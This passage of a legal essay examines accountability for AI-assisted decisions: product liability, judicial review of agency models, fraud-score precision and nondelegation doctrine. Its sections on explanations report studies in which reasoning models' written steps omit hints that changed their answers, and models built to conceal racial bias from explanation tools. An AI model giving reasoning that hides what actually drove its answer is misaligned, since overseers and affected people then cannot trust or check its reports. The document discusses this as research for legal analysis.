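Terms that the injured person has accepted are a greater threat to accountability. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the conditions under which it sells tickets. That defence failed for lack of evidence because the airline did not give Rivers a copy of the relevant part. A company that produced a clear and lawful term might succeed. Consumer law often limits such terms, but it does not void all of them.

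A defendant can also reduce what it pays by blaming another firm. The Assembly analysis of California's bill describes a hypothetical navigation company, XYZ Corp., that skips safety tests. When its software encounters an unmarked road closure, it makes a car accelerate into a pedestrian. XYZ may argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override. If the argument succeeds, the pedestrian's award against XYZ would shrink by the carmaker's share of the fault, so the pedestrian would be wise to sue both companies.

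### Defective software in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, though it exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

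Claimants also get help with proof. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person. They still have some defences. In many member states, for example, they are not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

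The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers, which is death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. The preamble says that financial loss alone, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability. A person wrongly refused a loan or a job because of a model's score must therefore rely on other law.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with some of those claims. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those against companies that merely use AI. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's rules on fault and proof still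 govern these claims.

### What an unexpected act can still excuse

Where a plaintiff must prove fault, a system's unexpected behaviour can still help the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that learning systems can act in ways neither their developers nor their users could foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame.

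XYZ Corp. is an easy case because it skipped the tests. If it had followed every recognised protocol and the software had still failed at a kind of junction nobody had thought to test, the pedestrian would have trouble showing carelessness. Outside California, XYZ might also argue that the software's choice was an independent event that broke the chain of causation. That argument is weak when the software was doing the job XYZ sold it to do, because a company that puts a system in charge of steering can expect it to make steering mistakes.

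Courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events. After *Moffatt*, no airline can plausibly say that it could not have foreseen a chatbot inventing a refund rule. An airline would have a better case if it knew of no way for its chatbot to access payments, but the chatbot found a flaw in another firm's system and emptied a customer's account. Publicity about one such incident would make it harder for the next company to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

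Causation may be the more lasting problem, and a company can exploit it even when its AI system is ordinary. Workday argues that its three challenged features came from two different companies, used different training data, and had no effect unless each customer switched them on and configured them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age collective. Rejected applicants rarely know what software an employer used, let alone which settings.

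People who sue may still be unable to get the best evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the court held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Mobley and the other plaintiffs will have to prove any disparity from other records.

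## Can a decision survive judicial review if nobody can explain the model?

Derek Mobley has to prove that Workday's software discriminated, and he has to do so without seeing the company's own tests of it. Someone who challenges a US federal agency starts in a stronger position, because the agency must show the court what it considered and why it acted. An agency that cannot explain its model may struggle to show why it acted.

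A decision can survive judicial review even if nobody can explain the model. For decades, judges have upheld decisions that relied on computer models without asking agencies to account for every number. They ask why it was reasonable to rely on the model. Agencies can answer that more easily for a forecast used to support a general rule than for a score that causes one person to lose a benefit.

### What the judge checks

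The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. The best-known explanation of those words comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. In 1977 the federal road-safety agency decided to require new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and it expected 60% of them to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly of a kind that owners could easily detach. The agency concluded that the standard might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion, and repealed it.

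The Court held the repeal unlawful. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have insisted on airbags, but it had not written one sentence about that option. The opinion describes four faults that normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence.
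- Its explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

Judges may not overturn an agency's decision merely because they would have chosen differently. In *Bowman Transportation* (1974), the Supreme Court repeated that a judge's inquiry into the facts should be "searching and careful" but that the standard of review is narrow. The agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

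In *State Farm*, the agency's defenders argued that "substantial uncertainty" about whether people would use the seat belts justified the repeal. The Court accepted that an agency may act under uncertainty, but said it must explain the evidence it has rather than just cite "substantial uncertainty". An agency that tells a judge that nobody can explain its model is making a similar argument, and the judge can ask what the agency does know, such as which records it fed in and how often the model has been wrong.

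### The agency's own reasons

The defenders of the repeal also raised several objections to compulsory airbags, including the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The Court refused to consider these objections because the agency had not relied on them when it acted. This bar on after-the-fact rationalisation is called the *Chenery* rule, after two cases from the 1940s.

In the first, the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from converting shares they bought during its reorganisation, because it thought earlier court decisions required this. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that they did not, and it would not supply a better ground. The commission then reached the same result for its own reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. So a person who wins under this rule may get only a better explanation of the same refusal. If Joan's agency were subject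 to the APA and lost on this ground, it could discard her score, have someone reread her file, and refuse her again.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) addresses what evidence a court should examine. The Secretary of Transportation had approved funds for a motorway through a Memphis park without stating why no other route would do. The government defended the choice with sworn statements that officials wrote for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court told the lower court to examine the full record from the time of the decision, and to question the officials if that record was inadequate. Where an agency has used AI, the record may need to include the prompts and outputs. In the humanities-grants case, these came to light only after the judge's 2025 order.

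A court can also reject a reason that is sensible on paper. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But Ross had begun working on the question a week after taking office, with no concern for that law, according to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). His staff had then looked for an agency that would request the data. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason could not explain the decision. "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", Chief Justice Roberts wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. Roberts also wrote that courts should rarely examine such an extensive record, so a judge will usually accept an agency's explanation unless something suggests it is false.

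### What judges asked of older models

Agencies were using computers to forecast pollution, fuel prices and road accidents long before machine learning was common, and judges gave them considerable leeway. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to tell its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculations.

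Some scholars regard this as the Court's normal approach. In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule propose a much less demanding test than the one lawyers usually take from *State Farm*. They describe that case as a favourite of law professors that lies "well outside the mainstream" of the Court's decisions, and treat *Baltimore Gas* as the better guide.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, has asked for more. In *Small Refiner* (1983), a case about lead in petrol, it held that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and methods and give a full analytical defence of any part that someone challenges. In *Appalachian Power* (2001), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited each state's pollution using forecasts of how much its power plants would run in 2007. Plants in some states had already passed the 2007 level,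 and the court sent the forecasts back for a better explanation. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers* (2007), the court struck down limits on lorry drivers' hours because the agency that set them had not let the public comment on how it modelled fatigue and crashes, and had not explained important steps.

People had written the equations in those models, so an engineer at a haulage company could look for the faulty step. A large neural network has no equivalent step to find. But the challengers in *Appalachian Power* did not need to look inside the model, because they could compare its forecasts with what had happened. Someone challenging a neural network can do the same if the agency has kept the network's results.

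Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. Pierce (2026) explains in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that, since *Portland Cement* (1973), the D.C. Circuit has required agencies to publish the technical data behind a proposed rule in time for public comment. An agency that buys a commercial model may not have the model's training data to publish. SweetREX, a government AI tool for reviewing regulations, runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the Center for Progressive Reform argues that the government is unlikely to fully understand how the model was trained.

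### A flag that is usually wrong

An agency that uses a model on individual cases must justify both adopting the model and each refusal. A low error rate may justify adopting the model, but it does not explain why Joan was refused or address her complaint that the payroll record was out of date.

Courts examine the reasons for individual decisions. In a decision published by FindLaw, the D.C. Circuit ruled for a woman named Trongone, whose application the tax authority had rejected for certain years. The authority had decided that the application was tainted and so could not have helped its investigation. The record did not support this, and the court held that it was arbitrary to rely on that label instead of examining the application's merits. An organisation can use a risk score in the same way, as a substitute for examining the merits of a case.

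Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged claims, about 25%, are fraudulent. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, calls this proportion the model's precision. The 80% is its sensitivity, and the 95% of honest claims that it correctly leaves alone is its specificity. Precision also depends on how common fraud is:

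precision = (0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 25%

A vendor can make this model look much better without lying. The model classifies 94.7% of all claims correctly, though a program that never flagged anyone would score 98%. If the vendor had tested it on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, 94% of its flags would have been right. An agency that relied on that 94% figure for its own claims would risk giving a court an explanation that contradicts the evidence, which is one of the faults listed in *State Farm*.

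The flag is still a good reason to investigate. Inspectors would expect to find 13 frauds in 650 claims picked at random, but they find 160 in the 650 that the model flags. Test results alone are enough for the agency to defend investigating the flagged claims, as long as the model does not select people on a basis the law forbids.

Refusing every flagged claim would be much harder to defend, because the agency would wrongly refuse 490 out of 650 people. If the law requires it to show that fraud is more likely than not, a one-in-four chance falls well short. If an inspector follows up a flag and finds an undeclared salary, the agency has a proper ground for refusal and can defend the decision without mentioning the model. If the inspector finds nothing, the agency has only the flag and should pay the claim.

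The inspector also needs to know what to look for. For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to score childcare-benefit claims for fraud. Staff who reviewed high-scoring claims received no information about why the system had flagged them, according to Cofone's *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

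A stricter threshold would make each flag more reliable. If the model caught only 40% of frauds but wrongly flagged just one honest claim in a thousand, about 89% of its flags would be right, so a refusal based on the flag alone would usually be correct. But about one flagged person in nine would still be honest, and if that person's file contained proof that the claim was honest, the agency would have ignored an important part of the problem.

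Even the 80% in this example would be hard to establish. An agency can confirm fraud only by investigating a claim, so if it investigates only flagged claims, it won't learn about the 40 frauds that the model missed. To give a court a reliable figure, it would also have to audit a random sample of the claims that the model passed.

### When the explanation is not the reason

An agency might try to use software to explain the model. Feature-attribution methods estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a score, often by varying the inputs and recording how the score changes. Joan might learn that her recorded hours lowered her score by nine points and her short tenancy lowered it by four.

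Such figures can mislead. Hours and income usually rise together, so a method can divide the influence between them in several ways, and two methods may disagree. Some of the altered cases are also unrealistic, such as a full-time worker with no pay, and a model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in two popular methods. They built models that discriminated by race on real cases but used harmless information on the artificial ones, so the explanations could leave race out. Hiding the bias took deliberate effort, but a court relying on a secretive vendor's explanation might have no way to rule out such concealment.

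A language model can write out its reasons if the user asks for intermediate steps before the answer. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, often improves the answer. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping argues that the steps must also match the process that produced the answer, because *Chenery* rules out justifications invented afterwards. Ping cites studies in which models began with one line of reasoning and switched to another just before answering, and another study that found writing out steps can make a model's false statements harder to detect.

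Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better or worse. Officials don't plant hints in benefit files, but a caseworker's note could have the same effect. If the note says "probably lying", a model might recommend refusal because of it and give a missing bank statement as the reason.

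How much this matters legally depends on whose reason the court is reviewing, and *Chenery* concerns the agency's grounds. Suppose an official reads the whole file, checks that the bank statement is missing, and refuses the claim because the rules require one. That is the official's own reason, so it does not matter how the model arrived at its suggestion. If the official only clicks "approve", the letter states a ground that no person considered and that the model may not have used either. A court might never find this out, but if it did, it would have good reason to treat the letter as an after-the-fact rationalisation.

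Writing the reasons for a decision used to require someone to think about the case, which was a useful side effect of the duty to give them. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, observe that written justifications take time and that language models can quickly produce convincing ones. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) also addresses the rise of chatbots that can simulate reasoning. A well-written refusal is therefore no longer much evidence that anyone thought about the claim.

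An agency can run a model again, which gives it an advantage over a court trying to reconstruct what an official was thinking. If replacing only Joan's old payroll record with her current one raises her score from 38 to 52, then the old record made the difference between refusal and payment. The agency can show this without understanding the model's weights. But it must have kept the same version of the model, and a language model may need many runs because its answers can vary. The test also covers only the changes that somebody thinks to try. Caputo (2025) is more hopeful in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggesting that research into how models work could eventually give people more insight into models' decisions than into those of human agencies.

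### Is testing enough?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who defended agencies' use of machine learning in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and later work, think an opaque model can pass arbitrary-and-capricious review. In their view, an agency can meet the standard by explaining what the model is for, how its designers built it, and how they confirmed that it works. Regulators already accept something similar in medicine, where they approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that the drugs work.

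This is persuasive for the fraud flag, at least as a way of choosing whom to investigate. It depends on correct answers to test against, which investigators can often provide by establishing whether a claim was fraudulent. There is no such answer for whether a safety rule is worth its cost, or whether a documentary relates "at all" to DEI. An agency can check how often a chatbot agrees with its staff on those questions, but then it needs a reason to trust the staff. So testing gives a decision the least support when an official asks a language model for a policy judgement.

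Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue more broadly in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies power partly for their expertise and judgement. An agency therefore weakens its claim to that power when it hands its work to systems it does not understand. Katherine Strandburg emphasises that people inside government also need explanations, so that they can notice when a rule has bad effects and improve it. A judge could uphold a well-tested model without resolving either concern, because the arbitrary-and-capricious test sets only a minimum standard.

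Ashley Deeks, a law professor, wants judges to decide case by case what kind of explanation is required. That seems sensible, since a haulage company challenging a national forecast and Joan challenging her refusal need different explanations. But agencies would have to buy systems before knowing what explanation a court will require.

A more direct legal attack is that the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) argues that if an AI system used such a factor, an agency relying on the system has relied on that factor too, and that the agency cannot know whether this happened if the model is opaque. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruitment model that penalised résumés containing the word "women's", because its team could not be sure of removing every bias.

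The essay also argues that models trained on social media bring racist material into government decisions. This goes too far if it means that the presence of such material in the training data is enough to show that race affected a decision. Officials have also read racist remarks, and a court would still want to know whether race affected what they decided. Rerunning the model with only the applicant's race changed would give better evidence, although the model might also infer race from a name or an address.

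Judges have a similar problem with human officials, whose reasoning they cannot always see. An EPA official may quietly consider costs when setting air-quality standards, though the law forbids it, and courts generally respond by checking the agency's procedures. An article in The Regulatory Review argues against extending this approach to AI because agencies can avoid using AI but not people, and because officials swear oaths and have whistleblower protections. The second reason is weak, since the officials who adopt a model's output have still sworn their oaths. The first is stronger, particularly where a simple model that anyone can check would do the job about as well.

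In a more recent post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Coglianese predicts that courts will keep requiring agencies to give reasons, and warns officials against relying too heavily on untested AI. The main disagreement is over whether evidence about how a model performs can count as a reason. It probably can for a decision to investigate, but it should not be enough for a finding that a particular person committed fraud unless the agency has also considered that person's evidence.

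### Regulations drafted in minutes

In summer 2025 the *Washington Post* obtained a DOGE proposal to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. According to Ascher and Lewis, the plan projected a 93% saving in labour, and allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated repeal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. When they wrote, the expected surge in repeals had not happened, and the White House had been vague about the plan.

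More modest uses have gone ahead. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify comments as supporting or opposing a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and sentiment. Senior officials there also planned to have Gemini draft rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds", according to a report that Ascher and Lewis quote. The EPA has announced that it will use AI to help sort comments, under human supervision.

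Sorting comments by sentiment could cause legal trouble even if the labels are accurate. An agency must respond to the significant points in comments, however many people make them. Suppose 40,000 form letters oppose a rule on lorry brakes, and one engineer writes that the required part fails in freezing weather. A tool could correctly label the engineer's comment "opposed", but that label would leave out the point about freezing weather, which the agency has to answer. The D.C. Circuit has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries can breach an agency's duty to consider comments, and Ascher and Lewis think the same could apply to AI summaries.

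Ascher and Lewis argue that the law requires people to do a substantial part of the work. On their reading, the older model cases oblige an agency to explain how it chose a language model, what it asked, how it checked the answers, and why it trusts them. They also argue that an agency that merely approves the model's choice has not deliberated, and that a court may find its reasons contrived.

In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect less trouble from the courts. The APA doesn't forbid agencies from using computers to recommend policy, and contractors already summarise public comments. If an agency weighs the evidence, answers the main objections and explains its reasoning coherently in the published rule, they doubt that a court will ask how it used AI, unless something makes the judge suspicious. They see less risk if officials choose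 from three standards that a model has proposed, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, than if officials adopt a model's single proposal without further explanation.

That is probably a fair prediction of what most judges will do, since courts seldom examine how an agency arrived at a rule that makes sense on its face. It also gives agencies a reason not to disclose their models, because disclosure invites demands to defend a model that might otherwise never be questioned. Jones and Ünel recommend disclosure anyway, noting that an executive order from Trump's first term requires agencies to tell the public how they use AI. An agency that conceals a model also risks a judge finding out later and no longer trusting its other explanations.

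As of early December 2026, no federal court appears to have struck down a regulation because an agency used AI to write it. The former federal officials in the Bloomberg report expect that courts could strike down some rules for this reason. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

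The Supreme Court could also make the test easier to pass. Pierce, who wants to keep the strong version, thinks justices who stick closely to a statute's text could find good grounds for overruling *State Farm*. In 2008 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote that the duty to publish technical data had no basis in the APA's text. When Congress passed the APA, the Court's most recent ruling on the arbitrary-and-capricious test was a 1935 decision upholding an agency's action because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. Under a test like that, an opaque model would hardly matter, because a lawyer could supply the reason afterwards.

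The Court has shown no sign yet that it intends this. In a unanimous 2025 decision, it relied on the duty to explain a change of position. But the APA does not apply to the President. Pierce cites one count of 137 statutes that let a President act directly. If a President used one of them on a chatbot's advice, a court could not demand an explanation under the APA.

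## May an official hand a legal power to a machine?

An agency can give good reasons for a decision and still lose in court because the wrong person made it. Legislatures give powers to particular people and bodies, such as a minister, a commission or the head of a grants agency. The humanities grantees won partly on this ground, since no statute gave DOGE any power over their awards.

Officials have long had help from clerks, consultants and calculating machines, and the law allows this if the officials make the decision themselves. The law is less settled on how much of the decision must be theirs. In the United States, an official who approves everything a private adviser proposes has probably not violated the Constitution, but may have violated the statute that granted the power. If no official decides anything, a court may also ask whether the machine's output is a legal decision.

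### Congress, private bodies and subordinates

American lawyers use the word "nondelegation" for more than one rule. The best known stops Congress from giving away its power to make laws. Congress may let an agency work out the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", a general policy and some limits on the agency's authority. The Supreme Court announced this test in 1928 and has applied it loosely, accepting instructions as broad as regulating in the "public interest". Whittingham (2025), in *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine*, counts only two times the Court has used the doctrine to strike down a federal statute, both in 1935. One of those statutes let the President ban shipments of petroleum without specifying when or why he should do so.

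This rule seldom helps anyone who complains about a model. Buying a model does not change the statute Congress wrote, so if the statute gave the agency enough guidance before the purchase, it still does.

The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress, the President and agencies from giving a private body governmental authority without supervision (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). The doctrine rests partly on due process, because a business should not have to obey rules that its competitors write.

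A separate limit, which comes from the statute rather than the Constitution, applies to subdelegation, where an official passes on a power the legislature gave them. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide which parts of their networks the established telephone companies must share with rivals, and it left much of that decision to state regulators. The D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not do this. Officials may normally delegate to their own staff unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but they may delegate a decision to an outside body only if Congress has allowed it. An agency is still plainly responsible when a subordinate decides, but handing the decision to outsiders makes it less clear who is accountable.

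The court said that an agency could still ask outsiders for facts and advice. But it warned that an agency may not rubber-stamp other people's decisions and call them advice.

A court would probably ask who controls a model before deciding which rule applies, because a model is neither a subordinate nor an outside body. A model that the agency built and runs looks like office equipment. If a vendor runs the model on its own computers and changes it without asking the agency, the vendor looks much like the state regulators in *U.S. Telecom*.

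### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

The main private nondelegation cases began with a federal law of the 1930s that allowed the largest coal producers and their miners to agree on wages and hours that then bound the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because those setting the rules might have interests opposed to those of the firms that had to follow them. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance".

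The same issue returned in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC appointed a private non-profit company to administer it. Each quarter the company estimates what the subsidies will cost, adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts, and sends both figures to the FCC, which uses them to set the charge:

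contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the carriers' projected revenue

For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2%, so a carrier that expected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. The group Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had in effect let a private company set the charge.

The Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's opinion describes a company that the FCC dominates. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and will reconsider any of its actions from scratch if someone complains. The company "may not make policy" and must ask the FCC for guidance where the rules are unclear. The FCC can revise the company's projections before publishing the factor and for 14 days afterwards.

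The challengers replied that the FCC approved the figures automatically. Kagan answered that the company's recommendations could not take effect until the FCC approved them, and that this was enough "regardless of how freely given" the approval was. How often the FCC changed the figures did not matter legally, partly because a high approval rate is ambiguous. Former FCC commissioners told the Court that the company shared its projections informally first, so it and the FCC may have settled their disagreements before anything was public. Or the company's task may have been so narrow that they had little to disagree about.

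### A model whose advice is always taken

Suppose the FCC replaced the company with a vendor's forecasting model and approved every forecast. On Kagan's reasoning, the private nondelegation challenge would probably fail as long as no forecast took effect until the FCC approved it. The same would be true of Joan's refusal if her agency were federal, because the caseworker's click was the agency's approval and this doctrine does not require a court to ask how quickly the caseworker gave it.

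Kagan's innocent explanations for a high approval rate fit a scoring model less well. FCC staff could argue with the company about a draft, but Joan's caseworker got a number and had nobody to argue with. The agency might say that it settled its disagreements earlier, when it tested the model and set the cut-off, which is a good answer if true. The narrowness of the task explains a high approval rate well for a program that adds up revenue forecasts, but poorly for a model that predicts who is dishonest.

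The remark about freely given approval also follows several paragraphs about the FCC's control of the company. Agencies usually have much less control over a vendor. They do not appoint its board, and they may never see its training data. A model will also usually produce a score when a rule is unclear, without seeking guidance first. A challenger could argue that such a vendor is not subordinate to the agency. That argument would be hard to win while the agency can ignore the scores or switch the model off, because the Court put most weight on who had the final say.

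The vendor's interests might trouble a court more. If the vendor keeps 15% of every overpayment its model identifies, it profits from each flag, and the people flagged are in something like the position of the small coal producers. The agency's approval is then their only protection against a biased adviser.

Joan would do better to rely on the statute. *Consumers' Research* was a constitutional case, so the Court did not have to consider the warning in *U.S. Telecom* against rubber-stamping. Joan could accept that the click satisfied the Constitution and still argue that Congress told the agency to decide and the agency never did. Evidence that staff approve every score would be important to that argument. If the agency built the model itself, only the statutory argument is available, because no private party is involved.

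### Penalties that take effect before anyone approves them

The FCC approves the carriers' charge before they owe it, but federal appeals courts disagree about what happens when a private body acts first and the agency reviews its action later. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 lets a private corporation, known as the Authority, propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety and help enforce them under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*, in June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling and told that court to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

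In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reconsidered the case and again struck down the Act's enforcement provisions. A law firm's note, FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), counts this as the court's third decision in the litigation. The judges no longer objected to the Authority's role in making rules, because an amendment had freed the FTC from the Authority's policy choices, as the opinion on FindLaw explains. But the Authority could still investigate people, fine them and take them to court without asking the FTC. Although the FTC could reverse a penalty afterwards, the penalty applied in the meantime unless someone agreed to suspend it, and a person facing one might settle before any review. The court wrote that such a body "does not operate under that agency's 'authority and surveillance'", as quoted in the Daily Racing Form.

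The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. It reasoned that an administrative judge, and possibly the FTC, could review every sanction, and that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to seek permission before it acted. Because the challengers had attacked the Act as a whole, they also had to show that it could never operate lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fifth Circuit looked at what the Act required the FTC to approve, while the Sixth took into account what the FTC could choose to control.

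A benefits agency could set up a vendor's system in either way. If a caseworker must approve each suspension before the payments stop, the arrangement resembles the FCC's. If the system stops the payments itself and leaves people to appeal, the arrangement is vulnerable under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, because someone who cannot pay the rent may give up or accept less before the appeal is heard. The Sixth Circuit would be more likely to find the appeal sufficient. The agency has one advantage over the FTC because it can cancel the vendor's contract, while the FTC cannot simply drop an enforcer that Congress chose.

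Both disputes have gone back to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and other challengers filed their petition in May 2026, according to the Court's docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The federal government wants the Court to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. The petitions were still pending on 8 September, and the Court does not appear to have resolved the split by early December 2026.

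A related petition from Gulf Coast Racing relies on the Appointments Clause, which controls how people become officers of the United States. The Fifth Circuit thought the clause did not apply, because the Authority is not a government body. Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the Authority's directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. In September the docket-tracking website Supreme Court Report put the chance that the Court would take this case at 28%, compared with about 4% for a typical petition. Even if Gulf Coast won, the ruling would probably not affect most AI vendors, because the clause covers people in continuing positions established by law, and a software contract does not create such a position.

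### Is a model only a measuring tool?

Coglianese and Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* argues that machine learning can fit within the nondelegation rules. It likens a model to a measuring instrument, much as an inspector who reads a thermometer delegates nothing to it. A model has no business interests, so it does not raise the worry in *Carter Coal* about giving power to private parties who have such interests. Developers also cannot train a model until someone has stated mathematically what it should predict or maximise. Coglianese and Lehr argue that such a precise goal should easily satisfy the test for delegation, since courts have accepted "public interest" as a sufficient standard.

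But someone has to choose the system's goal. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that designing a machine-learning system involves policy choices, and that agencies leave those choices to the vendor when they treat the system as an ordinary purchase.

The cut-off is the easiest of these choices to see. Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a claimant is ineligible. Let *W* be the harm done by paying an ineligible person and *R* the harm done by refusing an eligible one. The expected harm from paying is *pW*, and from refusing it is (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusing does less harm only if

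*pW* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *W*).

If the agency thinks wrongly refusing a claim is as bad as wrongly paying one, it should refuse any claimant whose estimated chance of being ineligible is above 50%. If it thinks a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, it should refuse only above 80%. A claimant at 65% would be refused under the first view and paid under the second. Data cannot show which view is right. If the vendor supplies the software with the cut-off set at 50% and no official reconsiders it, the vendor has decided how much hardship is acceptable.

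A model's training goal and data raise the same difficulty less visibly. A model that learns from past findings of fraud will reproduce investigators' past priorities. If its developers train it to predict how much money an investigation will recover, it will favour large claims, even if size is not a criterion in the statute.

Some automated decisions are close to measurement. A police breath test is one, because the legislature sets the alcohol limit and a laboratory can check the device. A fraud score is less like a measurement, and ChatGPT's verdicts on the humanities grants were even less like one.

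Coglianese and Lehr's argument depends on officials specifying what the model should do. It is fair to call the model a tool if officials did this and can show it, but the same argument counts against the agency if the vendor did it instead. *Consumers' Research* supports this distinction, since the company could estimate what the FCC's programmes would cost but could not decide who should benefit from them.

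### "The one who decides must hear"

In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock brokers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The brokers complained that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. The law required a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it before deciding.

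The Secretary testified that he had dipped into the bulky record and read the brokers' written arguments at home. When the dispute returned to the Court in 1938, the Court cancelled the fees for a different reason: the brokers had never had a fair chance to answer the department's case. In 1941, in the fourth *Morgan* decision, it said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision, just as they could not question a judge about his.

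Officials must consider the evidence, and courts usually presume that they have. Courts drop that presumption if a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or if the record does not explain the decision. In the humanities-grants case, officials had to testify.

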